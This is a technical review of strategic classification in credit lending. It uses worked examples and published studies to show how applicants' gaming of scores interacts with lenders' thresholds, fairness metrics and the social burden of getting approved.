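If applicants respond perfectly, their scores should bunch at the threshold and leave a gap just below it. At a threshold of 0.65 in the example, 15 per cent of all applicants would score exactly 0.65 and nobody would score between 0.55 and 0.65. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, looked for this pattern in the 2003 credit data and found no visible jump at the prime-rate cutoff of 620. Differences in cost can't explain its absence, because they affect which applicants game the score, and those who do would still stop at the cutoff.

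They acknowledge that lenders use different cutoffs and consider more than the score. The smooth distribution could also mean that few people were gaming at all. Jumps do occur when people have precise control, as in their example of New York's high school exit exams. Teachers who graded the exams used to push students just over the pass mark, which created a jump in the scores there until reforms largely stopped the practice. Borrowers have much less control over their credit scores than those teachers had over grades.

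People also make mistakes when they know the rule. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, asked 100 Americans to advise a relative applying to college. Participants saw how much weight an AI system gave to each part of the application, such as the résumé and the cover letter, and divided ten hours of work between the parts. When the weights were similar, 35 of 52 people found the best division. When they were unequal, only 6 of 48 did, and most put too little time into the part with the most weight. People with a loan at stake might take more care than participants did in this short hypothetical task, but they would also face a much more complicated rule.

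The claim that the lender never refuses a qualified member of A assumes that applicants game perfectly. At a threshold of 0.65, 30 per cent of A's qualified members start below it and must game to be approved. If one in ten of them falls short, A's true positive rate drops to 97 per cent. Ebrahimi and colleagues showed that a lender can lose when applicants game badly if many of those who fall short are qualified.

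Assuming perfect gaming also makes the lender too strict. Jagadeesan and colleagues compared models in which people never spend more on gaming than approval is worth and never lose an approval because the threshold falls. Under mild conditions, the model with perfect gaming gives the highest optimal threshold. In the two-group example, a lender that sets the threshold at 0.70 expects to refuse 20 per cent of B's qualified members, but it refuses 40 per cent if nobody in B knows how to game the score.

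### What if the score doesn't separate qualified from unqualified?

Hu and colleagues note that their findings largely carry over to a lender that has to learn the qualification lines from data. But they still assume that everyone above the line repays and everyone below it defaults. Real repayment rates rise gradually with the score, so any threshold produces both kinds of error in both groups, even without gaming.

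If the probability of repayment equals the ungamed score and the rest of the example stays the same, an effective threshold e gives a true positive rate of 1 − e² and a false positive rate of (1 − e)².

| | Posted threshold 0.60 | Posted threshold 0.65 | Posted threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, A / B | 84% / 75% | 80% / 70% | 75% / 64% |
| False positive rate, A / B | 36% / 25% | 30% / 20% | 25% / 16% |
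| Gap in true positive rates | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Total error | 25.5% | 25.25% | 25.5% |

The two gaps still move in opposite directions, but much more slowly, and neither reaches zero. A lender trying to close the gap in true positive rates would have to lower the threshold until it approved nearly everyone, while one trying to close the gap in false positive rates would have to raise it until it refused nearly everyone. The choice is simply between 0.60 and 0.70 only when the score perfectly separates the qualified from the unqualified.

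A weaker version of the one-way result still holds. At a posted threshold of 0.65, the lender approves members of A whose chance of repaying is as low as 45 per cent and refuses members of B whose chance is just under 55 per cent. If the lender breaks even at 50 per cent, it makes unprofitable loans in A and turns down profitable ones in B. The result is weaker because the lender can still wrongly approve or refuse individual members of either group.

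The direction of the errors also depends on the assumption that B's qualification line is no higher than A's. Hu and colleagues motivate this with American college admission tests, on which disadvantaged students may score lower than equally able students from better-off families. In credit, however, the delinquency figures from Bakker and colleagues imply that a lender may need a higher score from Black borrowers than from White ones to expect the same repayment. The assumption fails if Black borrowers are also the high-cost group, but the evidence doesn't establish whether they are.

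With linear costs, the result reverses once B's qualification line exceeds A's by more than the difference in reach. If A's line stays at 0.50 and B's moves to 0.65, the threshold that suits A is still 0.70, but the one that suits B is now 0.75. At a shared threshold of 0.72, the lender refuses qualified members of A, the low-cost group, who start between 0.50 and 0.52, and approves unqualified members of B, the high-cost group, who start between 0.62 and 0.65.

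## Which thresholds does each fairness metric require once gaming is counted?

A lender that knows each group's reach can cancel out a difference in gaming costs by posting a separate threshold for each group. Each fairness metric determines how the groups' effective thresholds must relate, and the lender adds each group's reach to its effective threshold to get the threshold to post. A lender that ignores reach can satisfy a metric on its historical data but fail it in practice. Group-specific thresholds may face legal challenges, as Liu and colleagues note, but they show what each metric requires when nothing else constrains the lender.

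### From effective thresholds to posted thresholds

Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, proved that every posted threshold has an effective threshold on the ungamed score x, as long as larger changes cost more. Each metric therefore becomes a condition on the two groups' effective thresholds, e_A and e_B.

- **Demographic parity:** Pr(x ≥ e_A | A) = Pr(x ≥ e_B | B).
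- **Equal opportunity:** Pr(x ≥ e_A | qualified, A) = Pr(x ≥ e_B | qualified, B).
- **Equalised odds:** the equal opportunity condition, and also Pr(x ≥ e_A | unqualified, A) = Pr(x ≥ e_B | unqualified, B).

*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) uses the same formula for both metrics, applying it to all applicants for demographic parity and only to qualified applicants for equal opportunity.

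Recent papers measure fairness on the decisions made after gaming. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) describes this as the usual approach, and *Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also uses those decisions to define the gap between groups.

Once the lender has chosen its effective thresholds, it posts e_A plus A's reach and e_B plus B's reach. The posted thresholds therefore differ by

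t_A − t_B = (e_A − e_B) + (A's reach − B's reach).

The first bracket depends on the metric and on how scores and repayment vary in each group. The second depends only on gaming, although the reaches also change with the effective thresholds unless costs are linear.

### What happens if the lender ignores gaming?

In the earlier example, A's reach is 0.20, B's is 0.10, the groups are the same size and anyone at 0.5 or above is qualified. If A's scores still run evenly from 0 to 1 but B's now run evenly from 0 to 0.8, half of A and 37.5 per cent of B are qualified.

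A naive lender that wants to approve half of each group posts a threshold of 0.50 for A and 0.40 for B. If it wants equal opportunity instead, it posts 0.50 for both, which would classify everyone correctly if nobody gamed.

| | Parity, before gaming | Parity, after gaming | Equal opportunity, before gaming | Equal opportunity, after gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted threshold, A / B | 0.50 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
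| Effective threshold, A / B | 0.50 / 0.40 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.30 / 0.40 |
| Approval rate, A / B | 50% / 50% | 70% / 62.5% | 50% / 37.5% | 70% / 50% |
| True positive rate, A / B | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| False positive rate, A / B | 0% / 20% | 40% / 40% | 0% / 0% | 40% / 20% |
| Total error | 6.25% | 22.5% | 0% | 16.25% |

Demographic parity fails after gaming because the lender approves an extra 20 per cent of A but only an extra 12.5 per cent of B. These shares depend on both the group's reach and how many of its members start within reach of the threshold. B's scores span a shorter range, so each 0.01 of reach adds 1.25 per cent of B but only 1 per cent of A. Equal gaming costs would therefore not preserve parity. If both groups had a reach of 0.20, B's approval rate would rise to 75 per cent and exceed A's. With A's reach at 0.20, parity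 would hold only if B's were 0.16.

The lender that aimed for demographic parity also satisfies equalised odds, but only because the 0.10 by which it lowered B's threshold to offset B's lower scores happens to equal the difference in reach. It still makes more mistakes than the other lender. Equalised odds allows this because it requires the groups' error rates to match but doesn't limit how high they are.

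Equal opportunity still holds after gaming because both groups already had a true positive rate of 100 per cent, and gaming can't lower it. A more selective lender loses this protection. If it posts thresholds of 0.75 for A and 0.65 for B, it expects to approve half of the qualified applicants in each group. Gaming lowers both effective thresholds to 0.55, so the lender approves 90 per cent of A's qualified applicants and 83 per cent of B's.

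*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* reports a similar failure in a simulation using the 2003 credit scores. Applicants in all four racial groups could game their scores at a cost of 0.1, which raised them by a random amount between 35 and 70 per cent of the full scale. A naive lender chose thresholds that equalised true positive rates on the ungamed scores, but the rates differed once applicants responded. The lender had raised the thresholds for the white, Asian and Hispanic groups, and some qualified applicants in those groups fell short even after gaming. All groups had the same costs and chances of success, so the failure came entirely from differences in their scores and repayment rates.

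A fairness constraint can leave the groups further apart than no constraint would. Estornell and colleagues proved that this can happen when a lender posts a shared threshold and everyone has the same gaming costs. It does not happen in the example, where the approval gap after gaming is 7.5 percentage points for the lender that aimed for parity and 20 points for one that posted 0.50 for both groups.

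The argument relies on the gap between groups being small at very low thresholds, where nearly everyone passes, and at very high ones, where almost nobody does. Suppose the gap is widest at 0.50. A lender interested only in accuracy posts a threshold of 0.55, while one that also wants a smaller gap posts 0.70. With a reach of 0.20, gaming lowers the effective thresholds to 0.35 and 0.50, so the second lender ends up where the gap is widest. Under the paper's conditions, there is a range of reaches that produces this reversal if and only if the fairness-minded lender's threshold is the stricter one. The result applies to approval rates, true positive rates and false positive rates.

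Estornell and colleagues also looked for reversals in data on reoffending, law students and crime in local communities, but not in data on credit scores. When they used several features at once, reversals were common in the law school and crime data but infrequent in the reoffending data.

### What should an anticipating lender post?

An anticipating lender that knows both groups' reaches can choose the effective thresholds it wants. To satisfy equalised odds, it posts thresholds of 0.70 for A and 0.60 for B. Both effective thresholds are then 0.50, and the lender approves all the qualified applicants and nobody else.

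| | Equalised odds | Parity at 50% | Parity at 37.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted threshold, A / B | 0.70 / 0.60 | 0.70 / 0.50 | 0.825 / 0.60 |
| Effective threshold, A / B | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.40 | 0.625 / 0.50 |
| Approval rate, A / B | 50% / 37.5% | 50% / 50% | 37.5% / 37.5% |
| True positive rate, A / B | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 75% / 100% |
| False positive rate, A / B | 0% / 0% | 0% / 20% | 0% / 0% |
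| Total error | 0% | 6.25% | 6.25% |

Under demographic parity, the lender must make some errors because the groups have different shares of qualified members. At a common approval rate R between 37.5 and 50 per cent, the lender wrongly refuses 50 − R per cent of A and wrongly approves R − 37.5 per cent of B. These errors add up to 12.5 per cent of one group, or 6.25 per cent of all applicants. Outside that range, the total error is higher.

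The approval rate determines who bears the errors. At 50 per cent, the lender approves unqualified members of B, while at 37.5 per cent it refuses a quarter of A's qualified members. If wrong approvals cost the lender more than wrong refusals, as they do for the lender that Hardt, Price and Srebro considered, it will prefer 37.5 per cent. It then meets the metric by approving fewer people in A rather than more in B.

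In this example, a lender that achieves parity gets 6.25 per cent of its decisions wrong, with or without gaming. Gaming changes the thresholds the lender has to post and forces some approved applicants to pay for a higher score. If no score can exceed 1, even the strictest posted threshold for A gives an effective threshold of 0.80, so the lender can't reduce A's approval rate below 20 per cent.

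The lender also needs to know more than each group's average reach if costs vary within groups. Suppose again that half of each group has a reach 0.05 above the group's average and half 0.05 below it. With posted thresholds of 0.70 and 0.60, both false positive rates are 5 per cent, but the true positive rate is 95 per cent in A and about 92 per cent in B. More of B's qualified members start close to the qualification line, so a below-average reach excludes a larger share of them.

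### What each metric fails to detect

Many other thresholds also satisfy equal opportunity, because any threshold up to 0.70 for A and up to 0.60 for B gives both groups a true positive rate of 100 per cent. The lender could post 0.50 for A and 0.60 for B and still satisfy equal opportunity, while approving 40 per cent of A's unqualified members and none of B's. The true positive rate covers only qualified applicants, so it doesn't measure how many unqualified ones gained approval by gaming. A lender concerned about profit would avoid such thresholds, but only if it knew about the gaming.

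Approval rates rise when unqualified people game successfully. With a posted threshold of 0.50 for both groups, gaming widens the approval gap from 12.5 to 20 points. However, approval rates of 70 and 50 per cent would also be correct if nobody gamed and those were the shares of qualified people in each group. A reader cannot tell from the rates alone which explanation is right, and gaming by qualified applicants also raises them.

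Equalised odds does better here because it also compares false positive rates, which are 40 per cent in A and 20 per cent in B. But it can't detect gaming that leaves both groups with the same error rates. The naive lender that aimed for parity, for example, ended up with a false positive rate of 40 per cent in each group. A lender that wants to know how much gaming it rewards should therefore look at each group's false positive rate as well as the difference between the two.

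### What changes when the score only estimates repayment?

Suppose again that the probability of repayment equals the ungamed score, so that no threshold avoids errors. Half of A is still qualified, but B's qualified share is now 40 per cent. In Liu and colleagues' notation, where π(x) is the share of a group with score x and ρ(x) is the probability of repayment, a group's true positive rate after gaming is

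Σ π(x)ρ(x) over scores x ≥ e, divided by Σ π(x)ρ(x) over all scores.

In the example, the true positive rate is 1 − e_A² for A and 1 − (e_B/0.8)² for B. Effective thresholds of 0.50 for both groups no longer satisfy equal opportunity, because B has fewer people with high scores. To satisfy it, the lender has to set e_B at four-fifths of e_A. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the most accurate thresholds that meet this condition are about 0.556 for A and 0.444 for B.

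| | Anticipating lender, accuracy only | Anticipating lender, equal opportunity | Naive lender, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted threshold, A / B | 0.700 / 0.600 | 0.756 / 0.544 | 0.556 / 0.444 |
| Effective threshold, A / B | 0.500 / 0.500 | 0.556 / 0.444 | 0.356 / 0.344 |
| Approval rate, A / B | 50.0% / 37.5% | 44.4% / 44.4% | 64.4% / 56.9% |
| True positive rate, A / B | 75.0% / 60.9% | 69.1% / 69.1% | 87.4% / 81.5% |
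| False positive rate, A / B | 25.0% / 21.9% | 19.8% / 28.0% | 41.5% / 40.6% |
| Total error | 26.9% | 27.2% | 29.4% |

Equal opportunity now reduces accuracy even for a lender that anticipates gaming, though here by only 0.3 percentage points. The lender approves members of B whose chance of repaying is 45 per cent and refuses members of A whose chance is 55 per cent. About half of the 0.21 difference between the posted thresholds compensates for the difference in reach, and the rest compensates for B's lower scores.

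The naive lender also fails equal opportunity. It expected a true positive rate of 69.1 per cent in both groups, but gaming raises the rate to 87.4 per cent in A and 81.5 per cent in B. Qualified members of both groups are approved more often than the lender intended, and the increase is larger in A, where gaming costs less.

The middle column also happens to satisfy demographic parity. Liu and colleagues define a transfer function that maps any approval rate in one group to the approval rate in the other that produces the same true positive rate. Here the two approval rates are always equal, because B's scores are A's scaled down by a fifth and repayment is proportional to the score. With real credit scores, the two metrics usually require different thresholds.

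Equalised odds is harder to achieve. Hardt, Price and Srebro plot each group's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every possible threshold, which gives an ROC curve. One threshold per group can satisfy equalised odds only where the groups' curves meet, and in the example they meet only at the ends, where the lender approves everyone or no one. Everywhere else, the score is more informative about A than about B, so the lender would have to approve some members of A at random until its decisions about A were as inaccurate as those about B. At a true positive rate of 69.1 per cent, this would raise A's false positive rate from 19.8 to 28.0 per cent. Randomising also changes what applicants gain from a higher score, so the lender would have to recalculate their reach.

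When everyone in a group can raise their score by up to the same fixed amount, gaming moves the group along its ROC curve without changing the curve. In the simulation in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, gaming has random results, so the curves change too. A weaker applicant can end up with a higher score than a stronger one by chance, and no threshold can correct that. In the gaming-only version, even the lender that anticipated gaming only roughly satisfied equal opportunity.

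### How can a lender check its own decisions?

A lender usually sees only gamed scores, and it learns whether applicants repay only if it approves them. If it knows applicants' groups, it can easily check demographic parity by calculating approval rates from its decisions. The other two metrics also depend on how many refused applicants would have repaid.

Suppose the naive lender in the last table has 1,000 applicants from each group.

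| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 644 | 569 |
| Approved and repaid | 437 | 326 |
| Refused | 356 | 431 |
| Refused, would have repaid (unseen) | 63 | 74 |

If none of the refused applicants would have repaid, the true positive rate is 100 per cent in both groups. If all of them would have repaid, the rate is 55 per cent (437/793) in A and 43 per cent (326/757) in B. The lender's records alone are therefore compatible with equal opportunity and with a large gap in either direction.

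The most direct remedy is to approve some refused applicants at random and see who repays. Approving one in ten would add about 36 loans in A and 43 in B, of which roughly 29 and 36 would default. Only six or seven borrowers in each group would repay, too few for a precise comparison, so the lender would need many more applicants or a higher sampling rate. Applicants who knew about the scheme would also have less reason to game, because a one-in-ten chance of approval after a refusal reduces the value of reaching the threshold from 1 to 0.9, which shortens each group's reach by a tenth.

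A cheaper method relies on the fact that, in the basic model, people who expect to be refused don't game, so their scores are accurate. If the lender knows how likely people with low ungamed scores are to repay, it can estimate the missing row of the table. It can't learn this from its own approved borrowers, but credit-agency records may show how refused applicants handled their other debts, which is a rough guide.

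The lender can also look for signs of gaming at the threshold. Everyone who games stops at the posted threshold, so the borrowers there are riskier than those just above it. In A, the borrowers at the threshold started between 0.356 and 0.556 and have an average repayment chance of 45.6 per cent, compared with 55.6 per cent for those just above it. The difference is 10 percentage points in A and 5 in B, which is half of each group's reach. The lender could therefore estimate each group's reach from repayment alone, if repayment rises steadily with the score and applicants stop exactly at the threshold. Jagadeesan and colleagues found no cluster at 620, which suggests that the signal would be much weaker in practice.

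Before posting any thresholds, the lender can calculate how badly gaming might affect a metric. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, derive limits of the form

gap in use ≤ gap in the original data + L_A × B_A + L_B × B_B,

where B_A and B_B are the largest changes the lender expects in each group's scores and repayment, and L_A and L_B are the fastest rates at which such changes could widen the gap. The general bound allows for gaming, but some of the simpler versions assume that people with a given score remain equally likely to repay. Gaming violates this assumption, because someone who moves from 0.40 to 0.50 is still only as likely to repay as before.

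Such limits can be far wider than the actual change. Suppose the naive lender that aimed for parity knows only that neither group's reach exceeds 0.20. After gaming, A's approval rate could be anywhere from 50 to 70 per cent and B's from 50 to 75 per cent. The gap could therefore be as large as 25 points in B's favour, but it is actually 7.5 points in A's favour.

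## Do equal approval rates mean equal costs of getting approved?

A lender can approve the same share of each group while qualified members of one group face higher costs to get approved. Milli and colleagues proposed measuring this with the social burden, the average cost that a group's qualified members would incur to reach the posted threshold. The cost is zero for anyone who starts above the threshold. The burden gap is the high-cost group's burden minus the low-cost group's.

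### Burdens in the two-group example

In the example with identical groups, scores run evenly from 0 to 1, people at 0.5 or above are qualified, and raising a score costs 5 per unit in A and 10 in B. At a threshold t above 0.5, a share 2(t − 0.5) of each group's qualified members start too low, and they fall short by (t − 0.5)/2 on average. If k is the cost per unit, the burden is

2(t − 0.5) × (t − 0.5)/2 × k = k(t − 0.5)².

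| | Posted threshold 0.60 | Posted threshold 0.65 | Posted threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social burden, A / B | 0.05 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.23 | 0.20 / 0.40 |
| Burden gap | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Average amount actually spent, A / B | 0.05 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.10 | 0.20 / 0.10 |
| Amount spent plus value of lost loans, A / B | 0.05 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.30 |

Raising the shared threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 quadruples both burdens without changing the total error.

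The burden includes the cost of reaching the threshold even for people who choose not to pay it. At a threshold of 0.70, a member of B who starts at 0.50 would have to spend 2 to get a loan worth 1, so he spends nothing and goes without the loan. If we count only actual spending, A's qualified members spend twice as much as B's at that threshold, because a fifth of B's qualified members give up. If we also count the value of the loans they lose, B is again worse off, but by 0.10 instead of 0.20.

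Milli and colleagues considered a measure like the one in the last row but preferred the burden because the burden doesn't assume that people respond optimally. With the alternative measure, the disadvantaged group still never does better, but the gap between the groups no longer has to grow as the threshold rises. They left unqualified applicants out of the burden because a loan they can't repay may harm them.

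### Why greater accuracy raises the burden

A naive lender that weighs both kinds of error equally approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Milli and colleagues proved that any threshold that is more accurate than this 50% threshold once applicants game their scores also imposes a higher burden.

1. At the naive threshold, the lender approves everyone whose chance of repaying is at least 50 per cent, plus some people below that who game.
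2. Lowering the threshold adds only people whose chance is under 50 per cent, so it can't improve accuracy.
3. A more accurate threshold must therefore be higher than the naive one.
4. Raising the threshold lowers nobody's cost of reaching it and increases the cost for everyone who starts below it. Some of those people are qualified, so the average rises.

In the example, the naive threshold of 0.50 imposes no burden but gets 15 per cent of decisions wrong. Raising it to 0.60 cuts the error to 5 per cent and creates burdens of 0.05 and 0.10. The theorem doesn't imply that adding more burden always improves accuracy, and between thresholds of 0.60 and 0.70 it doesn't.

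A lender can set its threshold below the most accurate one. Milli and colleagues show that the Nash equilibria, here the thresholds a lender would have no reason to change after seeing how applicants responded, form a range with the most accurate threshold at the top. For group A alone, the range runs from 0.60 to 0.70. At 0.60, people who started between 0.40 and 0.60 gather at the threshold. Half of them are qualified, so the lender gains nothing by rejecting them all. A's burden is then 0.05 instead of 0.20, but a tenth of the group gets loans it won't repay.

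The proof assumes that applicants can be ranked by their likelihood of repaying and that they pay to move up this ranking. When a score combines several features, different rules can be about equally accurate but impose very different burdens. In *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) trained classifiers on data about credit card spending and default, adding a penalty for social burden to the usual penalty for errors. A mild penalty lowered the burden considerably with little or no loss of accuracy. They simulated the applicants' responses, so the size of the benefit depends on the costs they assumed. Still, a lender that can change the weights in its score evidently has options that a lender choosing a single threshold does not.

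### Why the gap grows with the threshold

Milli and colleagues then showed that a stricter shared threshold widens the burden gap in two situations. In the first, raising a score by one point costs both groups the same, but qualified members of B tend to have lower scores, which can happen even if the groups are equally able. In one of their examples, an employer treats grammatical errors in job applications as a sign of carelessness and so underrates careful applicants who are not native speakers.

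With a constant cost k per point, raising the threshold by one point adds k to the cost of every qualified person below it. If F_A(x) and F_B(x) are the shares of each group's qualified members who score below x, the gap at threshold t is

k × ∫₀ᵗ [F_B(x) − F_A(x)] dx.

Group B has more qualified people below every score, so each point added to the threshold widens the gap. The general theorem also holds for other cost functions, as long as the saving from starting slightly higher does not shrink as the threshold rises.

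In the second situation, the qualified members of both groups have the same scores, but raising a score by a given amount costs members of B κ times as much as it costs members of A. B's burden is therefore κ times A's, and the gap between them is (κ − 1) times A's burden. Both A's burden and the gap grow as the threshold rises. In the example κ is 2, so the gap equals A's burden. The ratio between the burdens stays at 2 as the lender becomes stricter, so an auditor who compared ratios would see no change.

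### The credit-score case study

Milli and colleagues illustrated both results with the 2003 credit scores of black and white borrowers. On the 100-point scale, the usual cutoff for prime-rate loans is 58. Black borrowers who repaid had lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, across the whole scale, so the first theorem applies. In their simulation, every point cost the same, and they tried several values for that cost. For every value, the gap grew as the threshold rose, and it grew faster when points cost more.

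In a second simulation, each credit score point cost more for black borrowers. The two disadvantages compounded, and the gap rose steeply even at moderate cost ratios. No theorem in the paper covers this combination, but it follows directly when costs are linear, because B's burden is then its burden at equal costs multiplied by the cost ratio.

When raising a score by one point costs both groups the same, changing that cost only stretches the curve, whose shape depends entirely on the scores. The paper defends its assumed cost ratios by citing the wage gap between black and white workers, which makes it harder for black borrowers to pay down debt out of earnings. But higher earnings also make a person more likely to repay, so the wage gap is weak evidence about the cost of gaming.

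### Equal metrics with unequal burdens

An anticipating lender that sets thresholds of 0.70 for A and 0.60 for B satisfies all three fairness metrics in the example and makes no mistakes, but the burdens are 0.20 for A and 0.10 for B. A now has the larger burden, even though its gaming costs are lower, because its threshold is higher. A member of A who starts at 0.65 must incur a cost of 0.25 to be approved, while a member of B with the same score is approved at no cost.

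Whether A or B is worse off depends on how selective the lender is. If it posts thresholds of 0.90 for A and 0.80 for B, both effective thresholds are 0.70 and the metrics still match. The burdens, however, are 0.80 for A and 0.90 for B.

Keswani and Celis, in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, explain why equal approval rates leave room for such differences. They calculate the rates before gaming and, in their main analysis, average the cost over all of a group's members, not only the qualified ones. With linear costs,

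average cost = share below the threshold × average shortfall × cost per point.

Equal approval rates before gaming equalise only the share of each group that is rejected. If the lender turns down half of each group, but the rejected members are on average 5 points short in one group and 15 in the other, the second group faces three times the cost even at the same price per point. In a simulation with 500 people per group, the cost gap widened as the scores became more spread out, even though the difference in approval rates stayed small.

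Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025) make the same point about equal opportunity in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*. A group's social burden is the share of its qualified members whom the lender would reject before any gaming, multiplied by the average cost those people face. Equal true positive rates make that share the same across groups, but the average cost can still differ.

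In a credit-score experiment, Keswani and Celis tested every pair of whole-number thresholds from 1 to 100, one for black borrowers and one for white borrowers. The cost of raising a score was 1 per point for everyone. Among pairs with nearly equal approval rates, the cost gap ranged from 30 points against black borrowers to 12 points in their favour.

The upper end of that range probably reflects thresholds that no lender would use. With both thresholds near 100, approval rates are equal because almost nobody gets a loan, and the gap approaches the difference between the groups' mean scores, which is 28 points in the Federal Reserve's table. A lender that approved the top half of each group would set thresholds of about 55 for white borrowers and 20 for black borrowers. If the people below each threshold were spread evenly, the average cost would be about 14 points for white borrowers and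 5 for black borrowers. Each point would have to cost black borrowers nearly three times as much for the two averages to match. Equal approval rates therefore don't guarantee equal costs, and at ordinary approval levels they may leave white borrowers with the higher cost.

### Adding the burden to the lender's constraints

Keswani and Celis propose that a lender minimise its prediction errors while keeping the cost gap below a chosen limit. When costs are linear, the lender can calculate the gap exactly from the formula above. For other costs, it can calculate an upper bound on the gap using only the smallest and largest possible costs of an additional point. This bound can be loose, and when they repeated the credit-score experiment with quadratic costs, far fewer pairs of thresholds met the condition.

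On the credit scores, requiring that black borrowers face no higher average cost than white borrowers reduced accuracy from 88 to 86 per cent. The resulting gap was −0.21 points among everyone and −0.03 among qualified people only.

Their other experiment used survey records of about 251,000 Californians to predict who earned more than $50,000. People could change only their class of worker, occupation and weekly hours, and the researchers set the cost of every change twice as high for Black people as for White people. An unconstrained classifier had a cost gap of 2.23. Requiring approval rates to be at least as high for Black people halved the gap to 1.12. Constraining the gap directly reduced it to 0.04, and accuracy fell from 84 to 82 per cent. But the approval rate was then 24 percentage points higher for Black people than for White people, so a lender that had to satisfy demographic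 parity could not have used that classifier.

Equalising burdens can also make one group worse off without helping the other. In the two-group example, a lender can equalise burdens at 0.10 by leaving B's threshold at 0.60 and lowering A's to about 0.64. The lender then approves some unqualified members of A, and the total error is 2.9 per cent. The most accurate way to equalise burdens is to leave A's threshold at 0.70 and raise B's to about 0.64, which gives a total error of 2.1 per cent. But A's burden stays at 0.20, B's doubles to match it, and the lender turns down 8 per cent of B's qualified members.

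For this reason, Barrainkua and colleagues propose reducing the worst-off group's burden instead of the gap between groups. Their method, which doesn't use group membership, retrains a classifier repeatedly, each time giving more weight to qualified people who would face a high burden to be approved. In tests on another set of American income data, it lowered the worst-off group's burden in all nine comparisons without reducing accuracy. In one comparison by race, that burden fell from 4.56 to 3.01 while the gap rose from 0.03 to 0.85. A regulator that looked only at the gap would have preferred the original classifier, even though both groups' burdens were higher under it.

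The same tests are weaker evidence against equal opportunity. Adjusting the classifier to equalise true positive rates raised the worst-off group's burden in eight of the nine comparisons, sometimes severely. But when the groups were men and women, the adjusted classifier approved no qualified people, so both true positive rates were zero. A lender would not adopt such a rule, and a better method of equalising the rates might have raised the burden less.

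### Should a fairness standard include the burden?

The case for counting the cost of getting approved is that qualified people should not have to bear a cost to be recognised as qualified. Milli and colleagues add that a high cost may discourage equally qualified people from applying, and that those who bear it may start out worse off, for example with debts they took on to get approved. Keswani and Celis see gaming partly as a way for people to correct a lender's mistakes. They describe two people with the same income and card debt who each receive $1,200. One pays it all towards the debt, while the other pays half and saves half. Their ability to repay is arguably the same, but the first ends up with the higher score. Keswani and Celis argue that if the lender's rule makes such corrections necessary, every group should be able to afford them.

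The main objection to a lower threshold is that it also lets more people who won't repay game their way to approval. With 1,000 applicants per group in the example, lowering the shared threshold from 0.70 to 0.60 saves qualified applicants 175 times the value of a loan, counting both what they spend and the loans they lose. It also replaces 100 wrong refusals in B with 100 wrong approvals in A. No calculation can settle whether the change is worthwhile, because applicants get the savings while the lender bears most of the losses.

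Keswani and Celis reply that gaming is a problem because scores rely on features only loosely connected to repayment, and that this doesn't justify placing a heavier burden on one group, especially if those features favour the majority. They argue persuasively against the gap between groups but say little about how high the burden should be overall. A lender could close the gap by making gaming harder for everyone who finds it easy.

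A gap can also have an innocent explanation. In *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) studied 9,195 American mortgages from 2018 and treated borrowers as rejected if their model rated them risky. Rejected women needed larger changes to qualify than rejected men, even when the model satisfied standard fairness metrics. Across the whole sample, women and men had almost identical credit scores and repayment rates. Adding a penalty for the difference in effort cut it by more than half, with modest changes in predictive performance. They treat a gap as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness, because one group's rejected applicants may be further from the threshold for reasons that bear on repayment. Their measure of effort also includes changes such as earning more, which are not gaming.

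The comparison also depends on whose costs are averaged. Fang and colleagues average over rejected applicants only, which Barrainkua and colleagues criticise because it ignores how many people in each group are rejected. At thresholds of 0.70 for A and 0.60 for B, qualified people who start below their group's threshold face an average cost of 0.5 in both groups, so this kind of average shows no difference. A's burden is still twice B's because twice as many of its qualified members start below the threshold.

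Another option is to compare what each group can achieve with the same effort, which is one of the measures in *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies* (2019). The true positive rate after gaming already does this for an effort of 1, the value of a loan, because it is the share of qualified people who can reach the threshold with at most that much effort. The groups can look different at a lower limit. If effort is capped at 0.5 and the two thresholds stay the same, 80 per cent of A's qualified members and 90 per cent of B's could be approved. Group averages also hide differences between members. In A, 60 per cent of qualified members need no effort, while someone who starts at 0.50 needs effort equal to the full value of the loan. According to *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026), how to make these costs fair between individuals is still an open problem.

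The burden is easiest to defend as a tiebreaker between rules that are otherwise about equally good, such as the shared thresholds of 0.60 and 0.70 when both kinds of error matter equally. Making it a binding standard would require data on each group's gaming costs and ungamed scores, which lenders don't have. An audit based on the scores in a lender's files would record a burden of zero for a borrower who had paid to raise their score from 0.60 to 0.70.

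## Does a lender that anticipates gaming widen or narrow the gaps?

A lender that starts to anticipate gaming changes its thresholds, which can narrow or widen the gap between the groups' rates. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the result depends largely on whether the lender would profit from approving everyone in a group. If it would, the group is called majority-qualified, and the lender becomes more lenient with it. If it would lose money, the group is called majority-unqualified, and the lender becomes stricter with it. Gaps therefore widen when the group already ahead is majority-qualified and the other is not. When both groups are majority-unqualified, a gap can also shrink or reverse.

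### Gaming by imitation

In this model, a person who games the credit score pays to replace their own score with one drawn at random from the scores of qualified people in their group. Only unqualified people have a reason to do this, and they decide before they know what they would score honestly, as when someone hires a stand-in to sit an exam. The lender knows how costs vary within each group but not any individual's cost, and it can post a separate threshold for each group.

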